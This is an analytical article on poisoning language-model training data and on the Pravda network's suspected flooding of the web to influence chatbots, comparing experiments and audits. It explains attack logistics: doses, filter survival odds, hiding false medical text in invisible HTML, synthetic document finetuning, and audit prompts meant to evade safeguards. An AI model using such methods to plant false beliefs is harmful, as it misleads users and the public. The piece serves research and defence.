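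### How much planted text survives filtering

In the gibberish study, the researchers put the poisoned documents straight into the training data. A real attacker has to get them through web crawling and filtering first. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely text posted in the comment sections of web pages is to get through. They simulated the posts on stored copies of pages and used the open filtering tools behind the Olmo 3 models.

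They detected comments on 3.4% of the pages they sampled. Where a page had comments, the planted text survived conversion to plain text 71.9% of the time, and 5.5% of the surviving pages passed the quality filters. Multiplying these gives

$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013,$$

or about 0.13%. To get 250 documents into the training data, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated posting. By the same arithmetic, the 99,000 documents needed for an even split in the toy calculation would take about 76 million pages. The odds would be different for an attacker who published on his own sites, and other developers filter differently.

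Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages before training on them. Graf and colleagues found that this removed the poison from gibberish documents but preserved about two-thirds of planted false claims. Rewriting can change a claim's wording without correcting it, so it doesn't reliably stop propaganda. Post-training offered more protection in their experiments. Planted preferences for one brand over another mostly faded in the larger models, which had up to 1.3 billion parameters.

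## Experiments that train false beliefs into models

The brand preferences that Graf and colleagues planted mostly faded, but similar preferences survived post-training in an earlier experiment by Zhang and colleagues (2024). That experiment was an early test of false claims that have to compete with true ones.

### Wrong answers to simple comparisons

Zhang and colleagues planted dialogues in which Mont Blanc is taller than Mount Everest, Europe is larger than Africa and HP printers are better than Epson's. If they divided the poisoned 0.1% of the training data evenly among their 100 comparisons, each comparison got about 1 million tokens, or 0.001% of the total.

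The factual errors survived post-training as well as the brand preferences did. But the post-training data was general conversation that presumably contained little about mountains or printers, so it didn't directly correct the false claims. The test was also lenient, because an attack counted as successful if it made a prewritten false sentence slightly more likely than a true one, even if the model would have hedged in a real conversation.

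Zhang and colleagues didn't look for the smallest dose that would shift a belief. Their headline figure of 0.001% comes from the gibberish attack, the only one they repeated with less poison. They argue that an attacker could poison 0.1% of the training data, because Wikipedia made up 4.3% of OLMo's data and an attacker could alter about 6.5% of Wikipedia, or nearly 0.3% of the whole dataset. But altering that much would mean vandalising articles on every subject, and the articles about any one medical question contain far less text.

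A false claim may last longer in a model if the post-training data rarely covers its subject. If so, a famous medical myth would be harder to plant than a preference for one printer, because developers train and test their models on medical questions.

### Medical misinformation in a public dataset

In January 2025, Alber, Yang and colleagues at New York University published a similar experiment on medicine in *Nature Medicine*. They used The Pile, a public collection of training text. According to the technology news site TechSpot, they chose 20 topics each from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. The Pile contained over 14 million references to these 60 topics, in about 4.5% of its documents. The team had GPT-3.5 write convincing false articles and used them to replace 0.5% or 1% of the relevant text in one of the three fields.

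Models trained on the altered data produced more misinformation about the targeted topics and more harmful content about medical subjects that the team hadn't targeted. When the team reduced the misinformation to 0.001% of the training data, over 7% of the model's answers still contained incorrect information.

A model trained on the unaltered Pile would also get some medical questions wrong, so the poison accounts for only part of the 7%. NYU Langone, the hospital system where the neurosurgeon Eric Oermann and his team did the work, still calls the increase in risk significant. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary by the US health agency AHRQ, also concludes that even a small amount of misinformation can produce a harmful model.

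The dose is also less tiny than it looks, because the 0.001% is a share of all the training data. The 60 topics appeared in 4.5% of documents, or 0.075% each on average. If all the false articles had been about one average topic, their share of the text on that topic would have been roughly

$$\frac{0.001\%}{0.075\%} \approx 1.3\%.$$

A model that simply matched frequencies would then give the false answer about 1 percentage point more often. The experiment is therefore compatible with the idea that a false claim's effect depends on its share of the text on its subject. One extra wrong answer in every hundred would be a serious problem for a medical chatbot, but it is very different from normally telling people that vaccines cause autism.

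The number of documents doesn't explain why harmful content also increased on untargeted subjects. Small models may be especially prone to this. In *What happens when you train models on false facts*, training a 3-billion-parameter model on a false claim changed its beliefs about control statements, which the training shouldn't have affected. An 8-billion-parameter model's beliefs about the control statements mostly stayed the same.

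Alber and colleagues estimate that a similar attack on the largest version of Llama 2, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles and cost under $100. This is an extrapolation that holds only if the attack needs the same 0.001% of the training data however large the training set is. In their experiments, the team altered copies of The Pile and trained much smaller models on them. NYU Langone's account describes the team injecting misinformation into GPT-4 and Llama 2, but outsiders can't retrain GPT-4 from scratch.

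The cost covers only writing the articles, which would still have to reach the training data. The team showed how an attacker could hide them in a web page's invisible HTML, where a crawler might collect them without visitors noticing. One of the team's examples was a fabricated study on the safety of opening a patient's skull without anaesthesia.

### Why benchmarks missed it, and a possible check

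The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on all five medical benchmarks the team tried. Medical benchmarks usually spread their questions over the whole of medicine, so errors on a few topics hardly change the total score, and a rise of a few percentage points in harmful answers can be too small to distinguish from random variation. To find out whether someone has poisoned a model's answers about vaccines, a developer has to ask it many questions about vaccines. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* cites the experiment as a reason not to use benchmark scores as the main sign that a medical model is safe.

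Instruction tuning and changes to the prompt didn't repair the poisoned models, so the team proposed checking their output against a biomedical knowledge graph, a database that links related medical terms, such as a drug and the disease it treats. An algorithm picks out the medical phrases in an answer and looks for matching relationships in the graph. If an answer claims that a drug treats asthma and the graph contains no such link, the algorithm flags it.

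NYU Langone reports that the check caught 91.9% of the harmful content in a simulation. That figure is the check's sensitivity, and its usefulness also depends on how often it flags good answers. Suppose 70 of 1,000 answers are harmful and the check wrongly flags 10% of the rest. It would catch about 64 harmful answers and flag 93 good ones, so most of its warnings would be false alarms. (The 10% is an assumption for illustration.)

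The check works on any model, regardless of whether a false claim came from poisoned training data, ordinary web misinformation or a retrieved page. It would probably work best on settled questions, where the graph is complete. A new treatment might look like misinformation because nobody has added it to the graph yet. The check also makes the graph's maintainers responsible for the consensus answer, so they would become a target for anyone who wanted to change it.

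### Training on synthetic documents

In other experiments, researchers take a finished chatbot and try to overwrite a fact it has already learned. Researchers at Anthropic described a method for this, called synthetic document finetuning, in April 2025. A language model writes thousands of documents that treat a false claim as true, and the researchers then train another model further on them. They intended the method for safety research, such as replacing a model's knowledge of dangerous subjects with falsehoods. They reported that the method worked for all but the most implausible claims.

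*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tested how deep such changes go. The researchers implanted 24 false claims, usually one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B, which had already been through post-training. For each claim, they wrote a description of a world in which it was true, with background and supporting detail. A language model then turned this description into 40,000 news articles, textbook passages, academic papers and other documents, averaging about 500 tokens each. The researchers mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages so that Llama wouldn't constantly bring up the claim.

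One claim was that traders unconsciously place orders at prices related to the Fibonacci sequence. The invented background included a researcher named Elena Marconi and an analysis of 14 million trades. When the experimenters later asked the model to improve a trading algorithm, it built the theory into its plan and cited Marconi's work. Many disinformation campaigns also use invented experts and studies that support one another.

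It is easy to train a model to repeat a sentence. Slocum and colleagues wanted to know whether the model would treat the claim as it treats things it learned in pretraining, which is all they mean by "belief". They used four kinds of test:

- **Direct questions.** They asked about the subject, and another language model judged whether the answer matched the false claim or the true one.
- **Indirect reasoning.** They set tasks that depended on the claim without stating it. After training a model on the claim that bakers cook cakes at 450°F rather than 350°F, they asked it to estimate a bakery's equipment maintenance costs.
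- **Challenge.** They told the model that its training had included something false, asked it to find the errors in a text that assumed the claim, or had a second model argue against it over four turns.
- **Internal probes.** They examined whether the model's internal activity looked the same for the implanted claim as for true statements.

A probe is a simple classifier. If $h$ is the list of numbers that represents the model's internal state after it reads a statement, the probe estimates

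$$P(\text{true}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}},$$

where the researchers fit the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ on statements whose truth they already know. They then apply the probe to the implanted claim. If the probe rates the false claim as true and the correct one as false, the training has changed more than the model's wording.

They compared this training with two methods that need less computation. Persuasive instructions in the system prompt also made the model use a false claim, but it often abandoned the claim when challenged. Direct edits to the model's parameters worked poorly throughout. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained models to accept facts supplied in a prompt, but the models still gave up those beliefs under push-back more easily than beliefs learned from training on synthetic documents. When challenged, a chatbot might therefore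 give up a false claim more easily if it read the claim in a retrieved page than if it was trained on it.

### Plausible and implausible falsehoods

The results depended heavily on how plausible the claim was. Slocum and colleagues trained the strict probe in the table specifically to tell implanted falsehoods from true statements. They used a smaller Llama model and tested the probe on claims that weren't in its training data.

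| Kind of false claim | Example | Under challenge | Strict probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Held up | Missed all of them |
| Earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Held up | Missed three of five |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Mostly held up | Caught them |
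| Contradiction of basic knowledge | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often gave way | Caught them |

The result in the first row is the least impressive, because the model had no contrary information and often favoured the false version before any extra training. The second row is more worrying for checkable political facts. The synthetic documents gave a false result for one of the earlier events, a 2022 Kansas vote on abortion. After training, the model rated the documents about that vote as more realistic than a sample of ordinary web pages.

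The model trained on the gravity claim used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but correctly identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that relied on it. A test with only direct questions would have missed this. Probe results are also limited, because a probe can detect quirks of the documents rather than disbelief. For instance, the synthetic documents used words suggesting surprise unusually often, and the probe may have learned to recognise that pattern.

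Slocum and colleagues also tried to predict which claims would take hold. The best predictor was the probability that the original model assigned to the false answer, which explained around 60% of the variation between claims on most tests. The model's ratings of how plausible the claims were predicted less well. Judging by probability, the claim that vaccines cause autism should be hard to implant, because current chatbots assign it a very low one. But it is less absurd than a new law of gravity, and a well-written version could resemble the subtle technical errors, which mostly held up.

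Across models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, the larger ones held the implanted beliefs at least as strongly as the smaller ones, and the method worked very well on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Extra reasoning did little to weaken the beliefs. A Qwen model trained on the cake claim included the common advice of 350°F in its reasoning but still settled on 450°F. The models changed position partway through their reasoning in 10% of cases or fewer. Slocum and colleagues suggest that current training gives models little reason to question their existing beliefs, and that later training could change this.

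### How many documents it took and what they contained

Slocum and colleagues trained models on 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents. The false belief usually appeared between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or about 1 to 5 million tokens, and more documents helped implant claims that contradicted basic knowledge. That document count is far above the 250 that planted a gibberish trigger, although the two experiments trained models in different ways. The token count is close to the roughly 1 million per comparison in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, which may be a coincidence.

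The results were about the same whether the documents' apparent sources were invented institutions, famous ones or not named at all, although plainer language weakened the belief somewhat. The finding about sources need not contradict Li, Cao and colleagues' finding that Llama 2 favoured a newspaper's version of a fact over a conflicting one, because Slocum and colleagues' documents all agreed with each other.

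Stating the claim clearly and keeping the documents consistent with each other helped most in implanting a false belief. Paraphrases of a single text worked about as well as varied documents for direct questions, but much less well for indirect reasoning. A campaign could therefore get a chatbot to repeat a slogan by rewording one article, but it would need more varied material to change how the model reasons about a subject.

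Warning labels had little effect. The researchers put a notice at the top of every document stating that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. When asked, the model could easily tell from the notice that the documents were untrustworthy. But training on them still implanted the plausible claims about as strongly as without the notice, which weakened only the claims that contradicted basic knowledge. This result doesn't show that fact-checking articles spread the myths they debunk, because the labelled documents argued for the false claim after the notice, whereas a debunking article argues against it throughout.

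The training documents were all in English, but answers in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean followed the false claim about as often as answers in English did. But in Waight and colleagues' experiment, training on Chinese state news shifted English answers less than Chinese ones. An English-language campaign might therefore reach speakers of other languages more easily than a campaign in another language would reach English speakers, but the experiments differ too much to establish this.

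Political attitudes seem to spread less evenly than single facts. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* trained models on liberal or conservative conversations and found that the shift in attitudes was weaker on questions further from the training topics, though it still affected a separate task that measured gender bias.

### What separates these experiments from a real flood

The experiments differ in how directly the false text competed with accurate text.

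| | Zhang and colleagues | Alber and colleagues | Slocum and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| False text in the training run | 0.1%, over 100 comparisons | As little as 0.001% | Half of all documents |
| When the model saw it | During pretraining | During pretraining | After post-training |
| Accurate text on the same subject in that run | Whatever the sample of web text contained | Most of the original text | Very little, only random web pages |
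| Later training | Example answers and DPO | Instruction tuning, which didn't fix the errors | None |

Alber and colleagues' design most closely tests whether flooding could change answers on well-documented subjects, because most of the accurate medical text stayed in the training data. Slocum and colleagues' results look much stronger, but their conditions were much easier for an attacker. After their model had learned the true facts, they trained it on a concentrated run of documents that contradicted those facts, with almost no text supporting them. They also tested it straight afterwards, while a commercial developer would normally put a newly pretrained model through months of post-training.

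Alber and colleagues' estimated attack on Llama 2 would use 40,000 articles of 500 tokens each. That is 20 million tokens, or 0.001% of the model's 2 trillion training tokens. Slocum and colleagues used almost exactly the same amount of text per claim, but in their experiment it made up half of the final training documents. In a full pretraining run the size of Llama 2's, it would be one token in every 100,000. False text can overwrite a plausible fact at the higher proportion, but that doesn't show that it would at the lower one.

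All three groups put their false text directly into the training data. Graf and colleagues estimate that about 0.13% of attempts to post text in web comments would get through crawling and filtering, so placing 40,000 documents that way would take about 30 million attempts. Writing the documents is easier than placing them. Slocum and colleagues paid about $80 per claim, or $16 with a cheaper model.

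A flood could also be easier for a developer to notice than these experiments suggest. Slocum and colleagues' models kept mentioning the implanted claim where it didn't belong unless the training data included the ordinary web pages and a special tag on each document. A model trained on false praise for the ALS drug Relyvrio, for example, brought the drug up when asked a general question about choosing a career in health policy. Asking models whether they held any surprising beliefs also often revealed the claim. A campaign diluted across trillions of tokens would be harder to detect in these ways, but it would also have a weaker effect.

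The missing experiment would train one model from scratch on data that includes the full accurate literature on a subject like vaccines, and otherwise identical models on the same data with increasing amounts of coordinated false text added before filtering. Each model would then go through normal post-training. *Layer of Truth* addresses part of this question by tracking how a model's internal representation of a known fact changes as misinformation is repeated during continued pretraining. It compares the process to the illusory truth effect, in which people become more likely to believe a statement after hearing it several times. But in continued pretraining, as in Slocum and colleagues' method, the model trains on the false text last, which gives that text an advantage.

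## The Pravda network and the dispute over flooding

Outside experiments, the best-known campaign suspected of flooding the web to influence chatbots is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that publishes millions of articles a year and has almost no readers. In 2025, one group of researchers found that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in a third of their answers. Another group found that they did so in about 5% of answers.

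The Pravda network has about 150 sites in dozens of languages, according to *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. About 40 of the sites are in Russian and target particular cities and regions of Ukraine, and about 70 target Europe. Others cover themes such as NATO or Donald Trump. Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, identified the network in February 2024 and traced it to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea. The network is unrelated to Pravda.ru, an older Russian news site.

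The network copies all its text from Russian state outlets such as RT and TASS and from pro-Kremlin Telegram channels, then translates it by machine. Its site for Taiwan spells BRICS as "BRIKS", the Russian spelling in Latin letters.

The Pravda network was publishing roughly 3.6 million articles a year in early 2025, according to an estimate in the American Sunlight Project's *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025). The US non-profit counted the articles that ten of the network's sites published over 48 hours, an average of 213 each, and scaled this up to 97 sites and a full year. News reports, such as Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), often present this estimate as a count for 2024, as does NewsGuard. The true rate was probably higher, because the sample missed some of the busiest sites. The site aimed at the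 United States, for example, published 3,474 articles in 48 hours, more than all ten sampled sites together.

That site had 955 visits in December 2024, and the average visit lasted 29 seconds. Half of the network's 67 Telegram channels had eight followers or fewer.

### Who the articles are for

The Pravda network's sites have no search function, their scrolling often fails, and photos overlap the text. The operators made no visible effort to win an audience, but they optimised the pages for search engines. The American Sunlight Project inferred that the intended readers were machines. It called the suspected tactic "LLM grooming" and warned that the articles could end up in training data.

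The report offers two other motives, which don't exclude the first. The operators may want to saturate the internet so that journalists and Wikipedia editors come across the material, or to make people believe a claim by showing it to them in several places. *Is Russia really ‘grooming’ Western AI?* mentions another theory, that the network exists to show Western observers how influential Russia is. A contractor paid by volume might also build a similar network without any theory of language models.

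The project argues, among other things, that the network appeared in February 2023, a few months after ChatGPT. But NewsGuard dates the launch to April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT, and other researchers put it as early as 2014. The network may have taken on a new purpose later, but its launch date is poor evidence of that.

The closest thing to direct evidence of intent is a January 2025 speech by John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who produces propaganda in Moscow. He told a round table there that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". This shows that at least one pro-Kremlin propagandist had the idea and recommended it to Russian officials. However, Viginum identifies TigerWeb and its directors, not Dougan, as running the Pravda network. NewsGuard's statement that it has "confirmed" the network's strategy goes further than this evidence.

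### NewsGuard's audit

NewsGuard tested ten chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity, on 15 false claims that the network had spread. It put each claim to each chatbot in three ways, which gave 450 answers. The "innocent" prompt was a neutral question about the claim, the "leading" prompt presented the claim as true and asked for details, and the "malign" prompt was meant to get the chatbot to produce misinformation, sometimes with instructions for evading its safeguards.

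The chatbots repeated the false claim in 33.6% of answers, debunked it in 48.2% and gave no real answer in 18.2%. When NewsGuard asked "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", six of the ten gave reasons for the ban, although Zelensky had not banned it. Truth Social, Trump's social network, was never available in Ukraine. Four reported as fact that fighters of Ukraine's Azov battalion had burned an effigy of Trump, a claim based on a staged video.

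Only 56 of the 450 answers linked to a Pravda article, and some of those answers debunked the claim. The chatbots therefore repeated false claims in at least 95 answers that contained no link to the network. Two of the ten chatbots don't cite sources, so some of these answers may have drawn on Pravda pages without linking to them. But the network copies its claims from other sources, and a chatbot could have found them there instead.

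An earlier NewsGuard audit also suggests that the 33.6% rate is weak evidence about the effect of flooding. In mid-2024, ten leading chatbots repeated false stories created by Dougan 32% of the time. Between then and early 2025, the number of known Pravda domains and subdomains grew from 59 to 182, partly because researchers kept finding more. The two audits used different stories, so the comparison is loose. But the rate barely changed while the network grew, so it may mostly reflect how NewsGuard tests chatbots.

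### A second audit and the data-void explanation

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, ran a similar test for the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*. On 22 April 2025 they put 13 yes-or-no questions to ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Microsoft's Copilot and Grok-2. They asked each chatbot every question eight times, four from Manchester and four from Bern, which gave 416 answers. Five questions came from NewsGuard's claims. Three covered famous falsehoods that journalists had widely debunked, such as the claim that NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine. The other five asked about details that appeared only in Pravda stories.

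The chatbots confirmed the false claim in 21 answers (5%). They linked to Pravda sites in 34 (8%), but used the link to support the claim in only four. In most of the other 30, they warned that the claim was unverified or associated it with disinformation, but in ten they presented Pravda as one side of "conflicting reports", and they told the user what Pravda was in only one.

None of the links appeared in answers about the famous falsehoods. Copilot never linked to Pravda when asked whether US laboratories were developing biological weapons in Ukraine, a claim that many news organisations have debunked. When the question named Armenia instead, it linked to Pravda all eight times. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that the links reflect **data voids**, subjects on which few reliable pages exist, so whoever publishes about them dominates the search results. On this view, chatbots cite Pravda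 because they find no better source, and users will rarely see it unless they ask about something very specific.

The explanation is plausible, but the audit supports it less firmly than the 416 answers suggest. Repeated runs of a question usually gave the same result, so all 34 links came from just five combinations of chatbot and question. There were 40 combinations involving NewsGuard's claims or Pravda-only details, and 12 involving famous falsehoods. If the chance of a link were really the same everywhere, at 5 in 40, the probability of finding none among the 12 would be

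$$(1 - 0.125)^{12} \approx 0.20.$$

A difference this large would therefore arise by chance about one time in five. Alyukov and colleagues, who call the study preliminary, report a statistically significant effect, but they treat the repeated runs as separate observations.

Data voids also explain the links better than they explain the false answers. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 false answers and never linked to Pravda. Its errors could have come from training, from other web pages or from guessing. Alyukov and colleagues think guessing is unlikely, partly because several chatbots made the same mistakes.

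### Why the figures differ

The wording of the questions probably matters most. Alyukov and colleagues asked "Did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", which a chatbot can answer with "no", while NewsGuard asked "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", which requires the chatbot to reject the premise. NewsGuard hasn't published separate results for its three kinds of prompt, so its overall rate of 33.6% could reflect no errors on neutral prompts and errors on half of the others. Writing propaganda on request is a real weakness, but Costello and colleagues found the same weakness in GPT-4o, and it can occur without a flood of web pages.

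In *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a think tank that studies extremism and disinformation, tested how slanted questions affect the sources chatbots cite. ISD asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek 15 questions about the war in Ukraine, each in five languages. The chatbots cited outlets and sites linked to the Russian state in 11% of answers to neutral questions, 18% for biased ones and 24% for malicious ones. The questions differed in substance as well as tone. For example, the neutral question on refugees asked how European states support them, while the malicious one asked for sources on refugees plotting terrorist attacks. So the increase partly reflects which topics reliable outlets cover.

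| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues | Maristany de las Casas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| Answers | 450 | 416 | 300 |
| Questions | 15 false claims, each in a neutral, leading and malign version | 13 neutral yes-or-no questions | 15 neutral, biased and malicious questions on broad subjects |
| What counted as repeating a claim | Stating it, even with a caveat urging caution | Confirming it | Not measured |
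| Repeated a false claim | 33.6% | 5% | Not measured |
| Linked to Pravda | 12.4% of answers | 8.2% of answers | Two links in total |

The coding rules account for some of the gap. In the second audit, ten of the answers that linked to Pravda described conflicting reports, and another ten called the claim unverified. Counting all 20 as repeating the claim with a caveat would have raised the rate from 5% to about 10%. Counting other cautious answers, which had no Pravda links, might raise it further.

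The citation rate also depends on which claims are tested. With the three famous falsehoods excluded, the chatbots that Alyukov and colleagues tested linked to Pravda in 10.6% of answers, close to NewsGuard's 12.4%. The two audits therefore found similar citation rates for the network's less famous claims, but they differ on how often chatbots endorsed those claims and on what caused the citations.

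Timing may also have helped the chatbots in the second audit, because they answered seven weeks after NewsGuard published its report, which named and corrected several of the false claims. By then, a search for Zelensky and Truth Social could find the correction, so NewsGuard may have helped fill the data voids it had tested.

ISD found two links to the Pravda network in 300 answers. This fits the data-void explanation well, because its questions concerned subjects that news organisations cover constantly, such as peace talks and NATO. But Russian state-linked sources still appeared in nearly a fifth of the answers, mostly from outside the Pravda network. ChatGPT cited the same RT article, reposted on an Azerbaijani site, when asked in Italian, Spanish and German for a list of Ukrainian war crimes. ISD didn't measure how accurate the answers were, so these citations don't show whether the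 answers repeated falsehoods.

### Data voids and flooding can coincide

Data voids can make grooming effective, although the title of the second audit presents the two as alternatives. The toy calculation for an obscure question, in which a few planted documents outweigh ten reliable ones, illustrates what flooding a data void would do. Alyukov and colleagues reply that a campaign aimed at voids would concentrate on niche subjects, whereas the Pravda network copies whatever pro-Kremlin sources publish. That is a reasonable argument about intent, but a network that publishes on nearly everything will fill many voids by accident, and a user who asks about laboratories in Armenia gets the same sources either way.

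Voids can also shrink or grow depending on who links to the network. ISD's *Link by link* (2025) identified 919 outside sites that had linked to Pravda articles in the year to July 2025. ISD reviewed one page from each of the 303 English-language sites among them. The writers treated the Pravda article as credible on 81% of these pages and explained that it came from a Russia-aligned operation on only 3%. Sites that presented Pravda as an ordinary source included The Atlantic, Politico and Forbes. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) also found the network's links in Wikipedia articles and in Community Notes on X.

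Search engines treat a link as a sign that a page is relevant and trustworthy, even if the writer cites the page to refute it. The links could raise Pravda's articles in the results a chatbot retrieves. They could also get the network's claims into training data through more reputable pages, since a developer's quality filter is much more likely to keep a Wikipedia article than a badly translated Pravda page.

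### Learned in training or fetched by search

"Grooming" can mean that a model learned a false claim in training or that the chatbot found it through a web search while answering. Alyukov and colleagues let each chatbot decide whether to search, as an ordinary user would, so their results mix the two. A tester can separate them in several ways.

The most direct is to switch search off and repeat the question. If the false claim disappears, it probably came from retrieval. If it persists, the model may have learned it, or may simply be agreeing with the question. To check for the latter, the tester can ask about similar claims that nobody has ever published, such as why Zelensky banned some other app. Let $r_{\text{on}}$ and $r_{\text{off}}$ be the rates at which the model repeats the network's claims with and without search, and $r_0$ the rate at which it accepts newly invented ones without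 search. Then

$$\text{effect of retrieval} = r_{\text{on}} - r_{\text{off}}, \qquad \text{effect of training} = r_{\text{off}} - r_0.$$

If the rates were 12%, 5% and 4%, retrieval would account for 7 percentage points and training for 1. Retrieval can also lower the rate, because a search may find a fact-check. Even a clear effect of training wouldn't show that Pravda caused it, since RT and many others publish the same claims. None of the three audits reports such a comparison.

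Dates can sometimes show, without an experiment, whether a chatbot retrieved an article from the web or learned it in training. One chatbot in NewsGuard's audit cited a Pravda article dated 20 February 2025 in support of the effigy story, and NewsGuard published its results on 6 March. Developers take months to train and release a model, so the chatbot must have retrieved the article.

Citations are less conclusive. A link to Pravda shows that the search system found the page, but not that the page determined the answer. Alyukov and colleagues note that chatbots often cite sources that contradict what they have just written. An answer with no link could still be based on a retrieved page.

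Comparing products built on the same model can also help. Copilot linked to Pravda in 28 of 104 answers, while ChatGPT-4o never did, although the Copilot mode that Alyukov and colleagues used was based on GPT-4o. Two products with nearly the same training behaved very differently, which suggests that the links depended on how each one searched and selected sources. (Microsoft may have changed the model, so the comparison isn't exact.)

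Open-weight models, which anyone can download, make it easier to study the effects of training because they can't search the web unless someone adds that ability. *Friend or Foe?* (2026) tested four such models, which started from the same base model and then received further training for different language communities. It asked them in Ukrainian, Russian and English about ten contested wartime narratives, including denial of the atrocities at Bucha. Surprisingly, when asked in Russian, the Ukrainian-oriented model resisted Russian disinformation least of the four, and the Russian-oriented one rejected it most strongly. The paper attributes such differences more to the content and languages of the training text, and to the format of the prompt, than to a model's national orientation. Developers can't make a model resist propaganda in Russian just by training it on Ukrainian text.

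### Pravda pages in Common Crawl

The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) looked for evidence of the training route in April 2026. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* reports that the web archive Common Crawl held 37 articles from the network in November 2024 and about 40,000 in English a year later. The network's operators had made their pages easy to collect by giving crawlers a full directory of them.

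DFRLab also tested whether Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta, had memorised propaganda, by giving it the first sentence of a known article and letting it continue. The model reproduced a January 2023 RT article about supposed US biological laboratories in Ukraine almost word for word, and came similarly close with a press release from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN. Neither text came from the Pravda network. DFRLab could not properly test for memorised Pravda articles because Llama's training data ends in December 2023, before most of them existed.

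The same test shows that a model won't necessarily reproduce text just because it is in the archive. In 2023, Common Crawl archived nearly 10,000 pages from a site run by Doppelgänger, another Russian influence operation, but DFRLab could not get Llama to reproduce any of the site's content. Meta may have removed these pages when it filtered and deduplicated its data. The RT article appeared in the archive at least 17 times, and DFRLab thinks this is probably why the model memorised it.

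As with the Chinese party slogans, a model may memorise propaganda without repeating its claims in answers. DFRLab predicted that the Pravda pages "will almost certainly skew" future models, but it used a base model, which had not gone through post-training, and did not test whether the memorised article changed any answers.

The quantities also look small. Each monthly release of Common Crawl contains roughly 2 billion items, so 40,000 pages would be 0.002% of a single release. The share of text on a particular subject matters more. NewsGuard has counted 207 false claims spread by the network, so if all 40,000 pages promoted one of these, each claim would have about 190 pages on average. That is well below the 2,000 to 10,000 documents that Slocum and colleagues usually needed, even when almost no accurate text competed with them. Most Pravda pages are ordinary pro-Russian news, so the real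 number is smaller. However, the network may have pushed some claims especially hard, there may be less competing text in languages with less text online, and the archive keeps growing.

### Blocking pages and filtering data

If a chatbot fetched a false claim from a website, its developer can block the site and fix the answer the same day. DFRLab contrasts this with false claims in training data, which it says can be fixed only by an expensive full retraining. That seems too pessimistic when the false claim is known, because the developer can train the model against it. However, instruction tuning didn't repair the medical models that Alber and colleagues poisoned.

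Blocking has limits too, because the network keeps adding domains and its claims also appear on the sites it copies from. Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *SWARM*, collected 2,183 search results in nine languages, and trained coders marked whether each one supported a recurring Russian propaganda narrative. A blocklist of propaganda outlets missed most of the results that supported one, because mainstream sites also carry such content.

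Having a language model read each page worked better but far from perfectly. The best one reached an F1 score of 0.73. This score combines precision $P$, the share of flagged pages that really are propaganda, with recall $R$, the share of propaganda pages that the model flags:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

If precision and recall were both 0.73, the model would miss 27% of the propaganda, and 27% of its warnings would be wrong. Smaller models often flagged pages that discussed a narrative without endorsing it. A search system that relied on these models could hide the fact-checks that a chatbot needs.

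*TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes how Tilde, a Latvian language-technology company, filtered the training data for its 30-billion-parameter model for 34 European languages. The company excluded web domains linked to Russian propaganda, using blocklists that draw on the work of bodies such as Latvia's media regulator. It still found a lot of anti-Ukrainian material in what remained, so it sorted the Russian documents into 200 groups by vocabulary and deleted the groups whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects. This removed about 5% of the Russian text.

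Unlike a blocklist, the method doesn't depend on knowing every propaganda site. But sorting by vocabulary can't distinguish a Kremlin article about Bucha from an independent Russian journalist's investigation of it, so Tilde presumably deleted both. A model trained this way has less Russian-language propaganda to learn from, but also fewer accurate articles to set against any false claim it later retrieves.

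### Operations by other states and contractors

DFRLab's audit also covered Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public-relations firms that Google exposed in 2024. The firms distribute Chinese state media through websites that hide where the material comes from. Common Crawl had indexed many of these sites, but its crawler doesn't run the JavaScript that loads their articles. DFRLab spot-checked several archived pages and found no article text.

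Glassbridge sites also carry paid press releases, which the crawler can read because they load as ordinary text. One of these was CGTN's press release for a documentary about the Iraq War. Llama could also reproduce companies' phone numbers and web addresses from such releases. A state broadcaster or any other paying customer can therefore get text into a model this way, but DFRLab doesn't show that the firms or their clients were trying to influence chatbots, and they may just have wanted publicity.

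## Fringe papers and an invented disease

False claims can also reach chatbots as scientific papers. Anyone can post a paper on a preprint server, a website that publishes research before peer review, and a bad preprint can look much like a good one. Researchers have tested how chatbots handle fringe physics papers, papers about a disease that doesn't exist, and retracted papers.

### Chatbots told to trust fringe physics

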